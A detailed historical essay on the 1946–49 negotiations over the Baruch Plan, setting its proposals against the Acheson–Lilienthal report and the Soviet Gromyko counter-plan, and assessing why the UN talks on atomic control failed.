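In his speech of 14 June, Baruch kept the Authority at the centre of the plan. Most of the fourteen measures he listed restated the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and Time's *Faces to the Sun* described his main proposals as an eloquent paraphrase of it. His changes mostly concerned what would happen after a violation.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch's speech |
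|---|---|---|
| Ownership of mines | The Authority owns or leases the deposits and does all the mining | The Authority brings uranium and thorium under its "dominion"; the form of control varies with the deposit |
| Inspection | Mostly a by-product of the Authority's own work; a court might help it enter suspect sites | Mostly a by-product of the Authority's own work; its staff have assured access, with no mention of a court |
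| Violations | Unauthorised mines or plants, and seizures, serve as warnings | Five listed offences |
| Penalties | None specified | As serious as governments wish, and as immediate and certain as possible |
| Veto | Not addressed | No veto may protect a violator |
| Stages | Raw materials come first; governments negotiate the timing | Raw materials are among the earliest tasks; the charter fixes the stages or a way of moving between them |
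| Ending war | Outside the plan | The only real solution, according to Baruch, but not one of his fourteen measures |

A state would commit one of Baruch's five offences if it:

- illegally possessed or used an atomic bomb;
- illegally possessed or separated material suitable for one;
- seized a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
- wilfully interfered with the Authority's work;
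- set up or ran a dangerous project without the Authority's licence, or in breach of it.

Baruch left the severity of the penalties to the governments that would write the treaty. He mentioned that the United Nations could punish individuals under the principles of the Nuremberg trials, where the Allies were then trying German leaders, but he did not develop the idea.

The change on mining received less attention than the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Baruch shifted responsibility for mining and refining to private industry. He did not go that far in his speech, where he called tight control of raw materials a keystone of the plan. But he did not repeat the consultants' rule that the Authority would do all the mining, and he promised "as little interference as may be" with existing private, corporate and state arrangements. Under that wording, a company could have kept running a uranium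 mine with the Authority supervising it.

This could have weakened the warning system. If some private mines were legal, a mine that the Authority did not run would no longer have been a violation in itself, and inspectors would again have had to track the ore. Baruch's list of offences did not mention mining, so an unlicensed mine would have been punishable only if the treaty classed it as a dangerous project. A carefully drafted treaty could have closed these gaps. Baruch presented the speech as an outline for discussion, and it is unclear how much private mining he meant to allow.

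### What the United States promised to do with its bombs

Baruch made his offer on the bombs conditional. Governments first had to agree on an adequate system of control that included renouncing the bomb, bring that system into effective operation, and set up punishments for violations. Once they had done so, he proposed that:

- the manufacture of atomic bombs would stop;
- existing bombs would be "disposed of pursuant to the terms of the treaty";
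- the Authority would have full information on how to produce atomic energy.

Baruch gave no date and did not say who would decide that the system was effective. He also made the offer subject to American constitutional processes. Earlier in the speech he had said that the United States stood ready to "proscribe and destroy" the weapon if the world joined in a pact, but in the operative passage he promised only disposal. He also said that before a country gave up a winning weapon it needed a guarantee against other weapons too, and perhaps against war itself. He did not list this as a condition, though a suspicious government could have read it as one.

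Baruch's own side had not settled what the promise meant. The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) record a discussion on 22 August between his delegation and senior officers. Admiral Richmond Turner pointed out that the United States had not definitely committed to destroying its bombs, although the public seemed to think it had. General George Kenney wanted the country to keep a stockpile in trust for a future United Nations force. Eberstadt doubted that other governments would accept this, and thought that either the United Nations or nobody should hold the bombs. Hancock admitted that the delegation had not decided whether any bombs should exist.

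Their difficulty was partly about punishment. General Lyman Lemnitzer argued that if there were no bombs, a country would gain more by secretly acquiring some. A member of the delegation replied that other countries would have a much longer warning in that case. Groves thought the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped. The month before, Truman had written to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it.

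The officers and delegates also discussed who would certify that each stage was complete. Hancock accepted that the United States could not make this decision alone. Kenney proposed the Military Staff Committee, which advised the Security Council, and, according to the State Department notes, saw an advantage in "retaining the veto". Eberstadt thought this a very good suggestion, at least for some types of condition. Some members of the delegation were thus attracted to a veto over the steps by which America would give up its bombs, even though the delegation wanted to abolish the veto over punishment.

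Zaidi and Dafoe find a "hidden U.S. veto" in the plan's stages, because the United States would give up little at first and could abandon the process partway through without losing much. Baruch inherited much of this advantage from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which had also put raw materials first.

### The case for and against removing the veto

Baruch argued from the failure of earlier disarmament treaties. Governments had tried simply renouncing weapons, he said, and nobody would trust that approach alone. A treaty had to make punishment certain, but the veto let a permanent member protect itself or an ally.

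He also argued that the Council could not spend months deliberating, because "the bomb does not wait upon debate". A state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, and sooner if it had prepared in secret. During the policy discussions Baruch had estimated the warning time at only three months to a year, although the basis for the lower figure is unclear. He wanted Americans to know how little warning the plan would give.

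Baruch's rule reversed American policy on the veto. The United States had strongly supported the veto when governments were drafting the Charter. As Wu recounts, the administration would not let the United Nations order American forces into action without American consent. Baruch's rule would have removed that protection in atomic cases, for the United States as well as the Soviet Union. The United States risked less, though, because it could count on more votes.

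Acheson, Lilienthal and other critics doubted that a vote could make punishment certain. The consultants had assumed that a serious violation would probably lead to war. Whatever the voting rule, punishing a great power would depend on whether other governments were willing and able to fight it. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on the historian Gregg Herken, call the veto "probably strategically worthless" for this reason. On this view, removing it would add little security and offend a government whose consent the plan needed. Time reported that after the speech delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

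The Department of Energy says the Acheson–Lilienthal report deliberately left out enforcement to avoid terms that suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union. Wu's explanation is that Conant had told the consultants at the outset that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council, and one of them thought it would be presumptuous for technical advisers to propose any. Both explanations may be true, but Baruch could still fairly ask what governments would do once the warning came.

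### A permanent member seizes the plants

While drafting the Acheson–Lilienthal report, one contributor imagined a violation by a fictional country, Ruritania. Its ruler sends soldiers to seize a plant and remove the Authority's staff. He needs about a year to make a bomb. When the other countries get no satisfactory answer about their missing inspectors, they go to war with conventional weapons, and their aircraft attack the plant first. If Ruritania has no veto, the Security Council can act against it under the ordinary rules, unless a permanent member protects it.

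If a permanent member seized the atomic plants on its own soil, it could veto any Security Council action under the ordinary rules. With Baruch's change, the other members could outvote it and approve penalties within days.

However, the violator would still hold the plants, have the same army, and need the same time to make a bomb. The United Nations had no army that could drive a great power out of the plants, so other governments would have to decide whether to send theirs. They could put the violator's leaders on trial only after capturing them. Hancock's doubt about American willingness to fight would apply under either rule.

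A vote would still give an attack on the violator the authority of the treaty and make it harder for hesitant governments to stay out. The violator could no longer use the Council to delay a decision. Governments might also agree more easily on an embargo, and a state that expected a quick and united response might decide against the seizure. These benefits depend on other powers being prepared to act.

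At the August meeting, General Charles Cabell raised the possibility of dividing bomb components among several powers, so that no country could use them alone and the Security Council could call them in against a violator. Others objected that a great power could veto this and, according to the State Department notes, that nobody could use the weapon instantly, even if a simple majority could order its use.

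Removing the veto would have mattered more if the violator was a small country protected by a permanent member. The Council could then have acted despite the protector's objection. If the protector stayed out of the fighting, the Council could probably have enforced its decision without a war between great powers.

A veto over the Authority's daily work would have been much more damaging than a veto over punishment. If a permanent member could block a survey or an inspection, it could hide a secret programme and deprive everyone else of warning. A Mexican amendment published by the United Nations (1946) would have denied every government a veto over the Authority's fulfilment of its treaty obligations, but the UNAEC's working committee had not agreed on it. A government could consistently have accepted that rule while keeping its veto over war.

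### Baruch's reply and Article 51

Baruch stressed that he wanted to remove the veto only for atomic violations. In a memorandum of 12 July, his delegation added that this would not impair great-power unanimity, since states would freely accept the exception when they joined the treaty. The delegation wanted the Council to handle less serious breaches as procedural matters, which the Charter already exempted from the veto.

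The delegation also invoked Article 51 of the Charter, which recognises the right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs. An atomic attack would clearly justify a response under this article, but by then the warning period would be over. The delegation therefore suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" to include certain preliminary steps. If the treaty counted the seizure of a plant as such a step, other states could lawfully respond as soon as it happened.

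This was a serious answer to the charge that the plan could not be enforced, but it weakened the case for abolishing the veto. States do not need the Security Council's permission to defend themselves, so a permanent member cannot veto self-defense. With the broader definition in the treaty, the great powers could have kept the veto and still had legal grounds for fighting a violator. Baruch would have lost the Council's power to order a punishment, which mattered to him because he wanted punishment to be certain, but a majority vote could not have made it certain either. The broader definition also risked letting a government attack a rival over an alleged preparation before any impartial body had checked the claim.

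### Were the changes substantive?

The Department of Energy considers enforcement Baruch's one major change and thinks he otherwise largely adopted the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. Zaidi and Dafoe find a larger shift, towards a more hawkish and business-friendly plan. They also write that the punishments included possible atomic attack. Baruch did not mention this in the speech, although Hancock had considered it in April.

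Historians also disagree about Baruch's motives. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he may have wanted to appear as the author of the plan, to reduce the American risk if it failed, or to protect private industry. They also note Shane Maddock's view that Baruch designed the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. The record of the August meeting only partly supports this view. Groves wanted the negotiations to win the world's sympathy in case the Soviets refused. But Eberstadt opposed even contemplating an alternative plan, because others might conclude that the Americans had purposely made an unacceptable offer and really wanted an atomic alliance against Russia. His apparent worry about giving that impression is some evidence that he did not see the plan that way himself.

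The texts support the Department of Energy's view on most of the Authority's powers. The main exception is the looser wording on mines. Baruch's penalties changed the politics of the plan more than its security. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on the early arms control negotiations at the State Department, judged that the clause would not legally have altered the veto in the Charter. But Wu reports that he thought it contradicted the idea of great-power unity behind the Charter, and that to the Soviets it looked like an attack on the basis of the post-war settlement. He concluded that it let them oppose the American plan "for the wrong reason". They could defend the veto, which every permanent member had, and say less about whether they would ever admit foreign owners and inspectors.

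## How did the Soviet Union answer, and what became of the talks?

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative on the UNAEC, answered Baruch's speech five days later, on 19 June 1946. He proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and give their owners three months to destroy existing ones. Governments could work out a system of control afterwards. For the next three years the two sides argued largely about whether the ban or the controls should come first, initially in the UNAEC and later in the Security Council and the General Assembly.

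### The Gromyko Plan

Gromyko submitted two documents. One was a treaty, Gromyko's *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). According to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that month, the countries that signed it would promise to:

- outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons;
- destroy existing stocks within three months;
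- pass laws within six months that punished violations severely.

The three-month deadline for destroying atomic weapons covered both finished and unfinished ones, which only the United States had (nuremberg.media, *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR*, 2021). But the draft did not deal with the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, or with the fissionable material they had made. The United States would have lost its bombs but kept the means of making more, and nobody else could have checked that the bombs were gone. The Soviet Union could have built the same kind of plants as long as it said they were for peaceful use.

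Each government would have enforced the ban at home. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, another press report, records that Gromyko defended this on grounds of sovereignty, telling the UNAEC's control committee in July that nations would punish violators within their own borders. National law might stop a company or a disloyal official, but it would not stop a government that had decided to build bombs itself, which was the danger that most worried the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants.

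Gromyko left international sanctions to the Security Council and insisted on keeping the veto, so a permanent member could have blocked any action against itself.

In the other document, *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (1946), Gromyko asked the UNAEC to set up two committees, one to deal with the exchange of scientific information and the other to draft the ban and then recommend methods of control and a system of sanctions. He therefore never ruled out international control, but his treaty contained none, and he gave no details of what the second committee should propose.

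Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the Soviet plan was a tactic. His telegram of 26 June, *501.BC Atomic/6–2646* (Smith, 1946), called it a "thoroughly disingenuous proposition" that would win the Soviet Union moral leadership on atomic energy and obscure the basic issue, which was inspection. Smith doubted that logical refutation would be enough and suggested that the United States offer to discuss control of all weapons, provided that this led to unhampered inspection of military establishments and factories. He thought a Soviet refusal would expose Soviet pretensions. An official in Washington agreed about inspection but warned that such an offer might obscure the issue further. Four months later, the Soviet Union itself proposed general disarmament.

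### Control first or disarmament first?

Each government was asking the other to take the larger risk at the start. The Baruch Plan would have had the Authority working on Soviet territory before the United States disposed of its bombs, whereas the Gromyko Plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could inspect Soviet territory.

Gromyko argued that it made no sense to stockpile atomic weapons if everyone agreed that atomic energy should serve only peaceful purposes. He cited the treaties against poison gas as proof that governments could ban a weapon without first controlling an industry. Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, replied that thirty countries had signed the gas protocol of 1925, but that all the major powers had continued their research and held large stocks of gas before and during the war.

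The history of poison gas gives some support to both the American and Soviet positions. European armies largely refrained from using gas against each other in the Second World War, so the Geneva Protocol's ban may have done some good, though fear of retaliation probably restrained them at least as much. But the armies kept their stocks, so the protocol had not achieved for gas the elimination that Gromyko wanted for atomic weapons.

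Dmitry Manuilsky, who represented Soviet Ukraine, made the same case with an analogy in June 1948. In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948), he imagined that Chicago had decided to stop the slaughter of cattle. The simplest way would be to forbid it and check that the butchers obeyed. But the butchers, hoping to get round the ban, would insist that the city first control the ore used to make their knives, and then the workshops that made them. Manuilsky said the Americans were likewise proposing to control things when they should control what people did with them.

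The comparison fails on the point that mattered most to the Americans, which was whether inspectors could detect a violation. City inspectors can see whether a slaughterhouse is working, but the UNAEC had concluded in 1946 that detecting the secret manufacture of bombs was "almost impossible". It therefore considered it vital to stop anyone from accumulating the fissionable material. Inspectors would have to watch the materials and plants needed to make bombs.

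The Colombian delegate answered more briefly at the same meeting. He could not see how anyone would verify the destruction of the bombs before a control body existed. He also claimed that the General Assembly had already settled the order in January 1946, because its resolution listed control before the elimination of weapons. This argument was weak because the same list put safeguards last.

The majority on the UNAEC accepted that a ban on atomic weapons was necessary. According to the American text that Gromyko sent to Moscow in December 1946, a ban was an essential part of any system of control but could not ensure peaceful use by itself (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1946). The Soviet delegation's best reply was its claim, in a speech to the General Assembly, that most of the Commission had agreed in principle to destroy the existing American bombs and that only the United States objected.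 This charge was hard to answer because Baruch's delegation had left open what to do with the bombs.

### The July rejection and the scientists' report

The UNAEC first tried informal talks. A subcommittee under H. V. Evatt of Australia met five times between 1 and 11 July 1946 without taking a vote. According to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), Evatt found three disagreements that the members would have to resolve before they could write a plan:

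- whether to ban atomic weapons in a separate treaty or within a general plan that included control;
- what kinds of international control the plan should contain;
- how the controls should be related to the United Nations.

Another committee, Committee 2, took over the discussion. On 24 July Gromyko declared that the Soviet Union would not accept the American plan. nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) places the statement in the Security Council, but the UNAEC's records list a meeting of Committee 2 that day. Two days later, the American, Dutch and other delegates asked Gromyko to explain his alternative in more detail. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he replied that the importance of inspection was "greatly exaggerated". He said that no inspection could guarantee peace and that only cooperation among nations could.

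On 31 July, with the politicians stuck, Committee 2 asked the UNAEC's scientific and technical committee whether effective control was possible and how it might work. The scientists, one from each of the twelve countries, met almost daily through August and finished a draft by the end of the month, but did not vote on it until 26 September.

The committee adopted its report unanimously. On the main question, it found no basis in the available scientific facts for supposing that effective control was technologically impossible. The Soviet member voted for the report with the reservation that most of its conclusions were hypothetical, because the committee's information was limited and incomplete, as the report acknowledged.

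The scientists had looked for a technical reason why control must fail and found none, but this did not show that any particular system would succeed. They declined to recommend a system or to discuss whether control was politically feasible. Still, their report showed that a Soviet scientist and his Western colleagues could agree on the physics, including the overlap between peaceful and military work that was the basis for the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

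Committee 2 next asked what safeguards each stage of production would need. All its members, including the Soviet Union, voted for this study on 8 October. The informal discussions ran until mid-December, and the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted their conclusions in its first report:

| Activity | Safeguard considered adequate |
|---|---|
| Mines and mills | Inspection, with guards, unrestricted access and independent weighing and analysis |
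| Refineries | The same, plus the right to shut the plant down and account for its contents |
| Small research reactors | Licences and periodic inspection |
| Larger reactors | Licences, inspection and supervision, and in some cases international management |
| Plants that separate uranium isotopes or extract plutonium (except beside small research reactors) | International management |

The last row reflects a measurement problem. An inspector can compare the material entering a plant with the material leaving it, a method called a material balance. The UNAEC concluded that this method was not yet reliable at separation and extraction plants. The records might balance even if material was missing, so the international agency would have to appoint the managers. The UNAEC thought these plants too dangerous to leave under national control even if measurement became much better.

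Unlike the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants, the committee did not consider international ownership of mines, or of ore still in the ground, to be essential. This made the plan less intrusive but removed the consultants' simplest warning sign.

### Molotov's arms-reduction initiative

While the technical work went on, Soviet officials grew dissatisfied with their own position. On 12 October, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and to Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project. He complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and looked weak because it appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. The historian David Holloway describes the letter in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a 2020 essay published alongside cables between Molotov and Stalin.

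On 27 October Molotov, in New York for the General Assembly, cabled Stalin a four-point proposal for a general reduction of armaments, with a ban on the military use of atomic energy as the most urgent task. The next day Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". On 29 October Molotov presented the four points to the Assembly. He attacked the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly and warned that "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else, may be found on the other side".

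The Americans pointed out that Molotov's four points did not mention international control. On 7 November Molotov proposed to Stalin that they add a fifth, calling for permanent international control under the Security Council, with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later, asking only that the inspectors of general disarmament be kept separate from the atomic inspectors, because disarmament would be temporary and atomic control permanent.

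The United States responded on 30 November with its own draft resolution. Molotov (1946), in *Cable Nos. 509-511, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]*, copied out the text and thought it might serve as a basis with some changes. ("Druzhkov" was Stalin's cover name.) Stalin agreed and told him which wording to insist on, but advised against proposing additions because he expected them to fail.

The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution unanimously on 14 December. It called for a treaty or treaties that would ban atomic weapons and set up a system of control and inspection. According to Holloway, the resolution incorporated most of Molotov's wording.

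The agreement left the main dispute open. The resolution placed the control system "within the framework of the Security Council", which suited Moscow because the Soviet Union had a veto there. But under the resolution the control bodies would derive their powers from the treaties that created them, which the Americans could take to mean that the Council's voting rules need not apply. The resolution also did not settle whether the ban or the controls would take effect first.

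### The vote of 30 December 1946

Baruch wanted the UNAEC to vote before the end of the year, when several of its members would change. On 5 December he asked it to adopt the main principles of the American plan. On 17 December Gromyko asked for more time to study them, and then stopped taking part in the debate. The Commission approved the principles without him on 20 December. A working committee then agreed on all the text except the clauses about the veto, which it left to the full Commission.

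Gromyko returned on 30 December and, unusually, spoke in English. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported his two main objections: the draft placed control within the framework of the United Nations as a whole, although the General Assembly had just specified the Security Council, and abolishing the veto over punishments contradicted the Charter. But Gromyko accepted, as Molotov already had in the Assembly, that the control bodies could make everyday decisions by majority vote. He offered to go through the American proposals item by item.

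Baruch insisted on a vote that afternoon. Ten members voted for the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Oscar Lange, the Polish delegate, said that Poland valued the work on the basic issues but would not support text on which the five great powers disagreed.

The Soviet Union did not veto the Baruch Plan in this vote, though people often write that it did. It did not vote against the plan, and it had no veto in the UNAEC, which took all its decisions by a majority of its members. The veto existed only in the Security Council, where the report went next.

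Kihss was too hopeful in describing the veto over punishments as the only major point of disagreement. Gromyko had asked for "absolutely necessary corrections" throughout the text and had again called for a separate treaty banning atomic weapons, based on his June draft. By abstaining, he avoided saying which parts of the system the Soviet Union would accept.

### The Soviet inspection proposals of June 1947

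The Security Council did not settle the matter either. It sent the problem back to the UNAEC in March 1947 and asked for a second report.

On 11 June Gromyko finally described the control his government had in mind, in what became the United Nations' *Proposals on atomic energy control* (1947). The Soviet Union proposed an international control commission with its own inspectors, within the framework of the Security Council. States would keep their mines and atomic plants. The inspectors would visit these periodically, check their accounts and stocks, and carry out special investigations if they suspected a violation. The commission could make recommendations to governments and to the Security Council, but the Council would decide any punishment, subject to the veto.

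The Soviet proposal was a real change from the previous summer, when Gromyko had offered no inspection. It still fell short of what the majority considered necessary, partly for technical reasons. The UNAEC had already concluded that inspectors could not rely on material balances at separation and extraction plants, and the proposal would have left those plants under national management. Special investigations might have helped, but inspectors would have needed a reason to suspect a plant first, and they might have found none if its accounts were in order.

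The proposal also kept the ban ahead of the controls. The control commission would operate under a second treaty, which governments would conclude after the treaty banning the weapons. The majority therefore still had to accept disarmament before it knew whether inspection would work.

The UNAEC instead completed its second report, which described in more detail the powers an international agency would need. It adopted the report on 11 September 1947 by ten votes to one, according to a declassified American chronology published by the advocacy group ICAAD. The Soviet Union voted against it this time.

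### What the Soviet Union vetoed in June 1948

By May 1948 the UNAEC had reached a deadlock. In its third report, it recommended suspending its negotiations until the General Assembly found that the situation had changed, or until the great powers and Canada found a basis for agreement among themselves. The majority believed the obstacle was now the general state of relations between the powers, which the UNAEC had no authority to deal with.

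The United States took the three reports to the Security Council expecting a veto. *501.BC Atomic/6–1148* (1948), a US State Department telegram, told the American delegation to finish before July, because Ukraine and then the Soviet Union would hold the Council's presidency over the summer. The delegation should ask the Council to approve the majority's work, and if the Soviets vetoed this, another member should propose simply sending the reports to the General Assembly. "In the unlikely event of an affirmative Soviet vote", the Council should adjourn while the delegation awaited new instructions. Washington mainly wanted to draw public attention to the Soviet refusal and prepare for a debate in the Assembly.

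The Council held two votes on 22 June 1948:

| | American draft | Canadian draft |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the Council | Approve the majority's plan and the suspension of the UNAEC, and send the three reports to the General Assembly | Send the three reports and the record of the Council's debates to the General Assembly |
| For | 9 | 9 |
| Against | 2 (Soviet Union and Ukraine) | 0 |
| Abstaining | 0 | 2 (Soviet Union and Ukraine) |
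| Result | Vetoed by the Soviet Union | Adopted as Resolution 52 |

Two years after Baruch's speech, the Soviet Union vetoed the Council's approval of a plan developed from his. The UNAEC had never finished writing a treaty, so the Council had none before it. Even if the American draft resolution had passed, governments would still have had to negotiate the Authority's organisation, its finances, the stages of the transition and much else, and then ratify the result.

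The Canadian draft passed only because Gromyko chose not to block it. He argued that the draft was a matter of substance, which he could veto, and that the Council's president could not rule otherwise. A permanent member could also have tried a "double veto", voting first against treating the question as procedural and then against the resolution itself. Gromyko said he would not put the Council through this, and abstained. He told the other delegates afterwards, "I kept my word and did not vote against the resolution."

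The Soviet veto of the American draft kept the UNAEC in existence, even though the Soviet Union rejected the commission's main proposals. Soviet and Ukrainian delegates had opposed suspending the commission, and Manuilsky called the suspension an attempt to wreck the Assembly's resolutions on atomic weapons. Because the draft failed, the Council had not approved the suspension, and its president, Faris el-Khouri of Syria, declared that the UNAEC still had the job of drafting a treaty.

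### Suspension and dissolution

The reports reached the General Assembly that autumn. On 4 November 1948 the Assembly, where no member has a veto, endorsed the majority's plan. But its resolutions do not bind governments, and the plan still needed Soviet consent. The Assembly asked the great powers and Canada to consult one another, as the UNAEC had suggested. It also told the UNAEC to review its programme and continue its work rather than stop, as a French delegate recalled in a United Nations record of 1949.

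During this session the Soviet delegation changed its position again and offered to conclude the ban and the control treaty at the same time. According to a United Nations record, a delegate in the Assembly's political committee had made a similar demand, that "control and prohibition must be enforced simultaneously". But even if both treaties were signed together, the ban could take effect on the day it entered into force, while an inspectorate would need time to hire staff, survey territory and learn how the plants worked. The offer therefore did not give the majority the working controls it wanted before the United States gave up its bombs.

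The UNAEC achieved little in its last months. In 1949 its working committee passed a resolution by seven votes to two, with Norway and Egypt abstaining, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet Union and Ukraine again voted against it. On 29 July the full Commission concluded that further discussion would serve no useful purpose until the great powers had found a basis for agreement.

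This was a month before the first Soviet atomic test, so the test did not cause the UNAEC's deadlock. The private consultations among the great powers and Canada went on for some months afterwards without success. Wu dates the final suspension of the talks to November 1949.

On 11 January 1952 the General Assembly dissolved the UNAEC and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission, which would also deal with conventional weapons. According to the American chronology from ICAAD, the Soviet delegation proposed the next day that a ban and "strict international control" should take effect simultaneously. It still wanted to limit how far the control body could interfere inside states. By then the Soviet Union had its own bombs, so a ban would have required both countries to destroy weapons.

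### What the Molotov–Stalin cables show

The cables published in 2020 confirm that Stalin took a close interest in the negotiations. He was on holiday in Sochi for part of the autumn of 1946, yet he approved Molotov's proposals within days and sometimes corrected the wording. The November offer of international control was his decision as well as Molotov's.

They also show why Molotov raised the subject when he did. He told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they omitted control, and he recommended the fifth point as a remedy. Skobeltsyn had given a similar reason in October. This suggests that the Soviet leaders were at least partly trying to fix a weakness in their public argument. The offer may still have been genuine, since governments often make real concessions under criticism.

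Holloway concludes from the cables that Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to their position at the United Nations, but he does not conclude that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Holloway thinks he also wanted to deny the United States any political advantage from its monopoly. Criticising the Baruch Plan while offering a coherent alternative would have served that purpose whether or not Stalin expected anyone to accept the alternative.

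Most of the cables date from the last three months of 1946, after Gromyko had already rejected the American plan. They do not record how the Soviet leaders reached that decision, or whether anyone in Moscow argued for accepting part of the plan. They also leave Molotov's "special inspection bodies" vague, with no indication of which Soviet sites Stalin would have opened to foreigners, or how often. A draft directive of November 1948, also in the collection, concerns an Anglo-American proposal for quotas on atomic production. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* summarises the Soviet position as being that quotas were useless without a ban on the weapons. This fits Moscow's public arguments and adds little about its private aims.

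The cables also do not show what Stalin would have done if the United States had destroyed its bombs first, as Gromyko had asked. In the 1980s, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. Gromyko knew both Stalin and the negotiations, but he was speaking forty years later about a choice Stalin never had to make.

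## Why did the plan fail, and could it have succeeded?

Stalin wanted a bomb of his own, many American officials wanted to keep theirs, and the two governments never found an order of steps that both considered safe. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that the plan would probably have failed even if any one of the causes had been removed. Historians mostly accept that the plan was unlikely to succeed, but they disagree about how much each cause mattered and whether either government was sincere.

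### Stalin's decision to build a bomb

The Soviet Union had run a small atomic project since 1943. Stalin turned it into a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima and did not slow it down for the negotiations. The programme's first reactor started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946, five days before the UNAEC voted on the American plan, and its first bomb exploded on 29 August 1949. The historian Vladislav Zubok, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, estimates that the programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one, although the Soviet Union was still rebuilding after the German invasion.

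Stalin does not seem to have feared the bomb or an arms race. He expected to catch up with the Americans or to offset their lead with larger conventional forces. If so, he had little reason to accept international control, which would have required him to give up a weapon he was spending heavily to develop in exchange for protection from a danger he discounted.

However, the dates show only that Stalin wanted a bomb, not that he would have refused every offer to give it up. The United States also went on making bombs while it negotiated, as any government might if it doubted that the talks would succeed. Soviet engineers were still struggling with an experimental reactor in 1946, three years before the first Soviet test, so Stalin was not close to having a bomb when he rejected the plan, as Williams (2005) claims in *The Quick and the Dead*. Nobody could yet guarantee that his programme would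 succeed. He had also expanded it in response to Hiroshima, so his decision to keep it was partly an effect of American policy.

### American attachment to the monopoly

The United States set off two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the UNAEC was holding its first committee meetings. The second explosion came within a day of Gromyko's rejection of the American plan. On 1 August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The act created a civilian commission to run the American programme. It barred the government from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country, even Britain and Canada, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

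Meanwhile, the United States and Britain were secretly buying up uranium. Through a joint agency set up in 1944, they had contracted for the Belgian Congo's ore and were trying to corner the world's high-grade deposits. Baruch was therefore asking other governments to put their ore under the Authority while his own was acquiring as much as it could. Zaidi and Dafoe note that even discussing international control risked exposing these purchases.

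American officials had several reasons for wanting to keep the bomb. The army had demobilised quickly after the war, and Wu writes that the United States tried to use the bomb as a substitute for large numbers of troops. Officials did not see how they could defend Europe against a Soviet invasion without atomic weapons. Many also thought that even a short monopoly would give them diplomatic leverage. According to Williams, Baruch came to believe that America could get what it wanted by insisting: "After all, we've got it and they haven't".

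Few of these officials were very worried about an arms race, because they expected to win it. In a 1948 magazine article, Groves compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. He thought Soviet uranium was so low-grade that exploiting it quickly would take a revolution in extraction methods. In 1946 the air force believed the Soviet Union was many years from having a fleet of bombers that could carry atomic weapons. It dismissed reports in the Berlin press that Soviet engineers were copying the American B-29, and grew concerned only when three copies appeared at an air display in 1947.

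Most of this evidence has a second explanation. The Bikini tests were in large part a result of rivalry between the navy and the air force, which disagreed about whether warships had a future in an atomic war. The McMahon Act provided that a later international agreement would override any conflicting part of the act. The uranium purchases began during the war. A government that sincerely wanted international control but did not expect to get it might have done the same things.

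Zaidi and Dafoe believe that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope and was negotiating only for propaganda. This is hard to reconcile with the August meeting at which Baruch's delegation and the generals worried about how long the stages would take and who would certify them. The American attachment to the monopoly was real, but because the Soviets refused the plan, Truman never had to decide whether to hand over a bomb, and nobody knows whether that attachment would have stopped him.

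The domestic argument over atomic energy also did the plan some damage. Conservatives who wanted the armed forces to oversee the American programme tended to join them in opposing international control. The scientists, who were the most effective lobby for international control, spent much of 1946 fighting in Congress for a civilian commission. Barton Bernstein, one of the first historians to study the episode from the archives, found that they gave this fight far more energy and thought than the American plans for international control. As a result, the Acheson–Lilienthal report got less criticism from friendly experts than it needed.

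### Espionage and mistrust

Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with evidence of a spy ring seeking atomic secrets. The story became public in February 1946. By early March the Soviet Union had missed a deadline for withdrawing its troops from Iran, George Kennan had sent his "Long Telegram" on Soviet hostility from the American embassy in Moscow, and Churchill had given his "Iron Curtain" speech. Lilienthal's consultants were writing their report during these weeks. Washington and Moscow were already quarrelling over Poland, Romania and Germany. Moscow had grievances too, including Truman's abrupt cancellation of lend-lease, the American programme of wartime aid.

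Historians disagree about how much the spying affected American policy. In Zaidi and Dafoe's account of the literature, Katherine Sibley argues that it undermined trust, while Gregg Herken thinks it made little difference. The timing supports Herken's view, at least on whether the United States would make an offer, since Acheson's committee endorsed the consultants' report about six weeks after news of the spying broke, and Truman approved Baruch's version in June. But the news probably made Congress more protective of atomic secrets.

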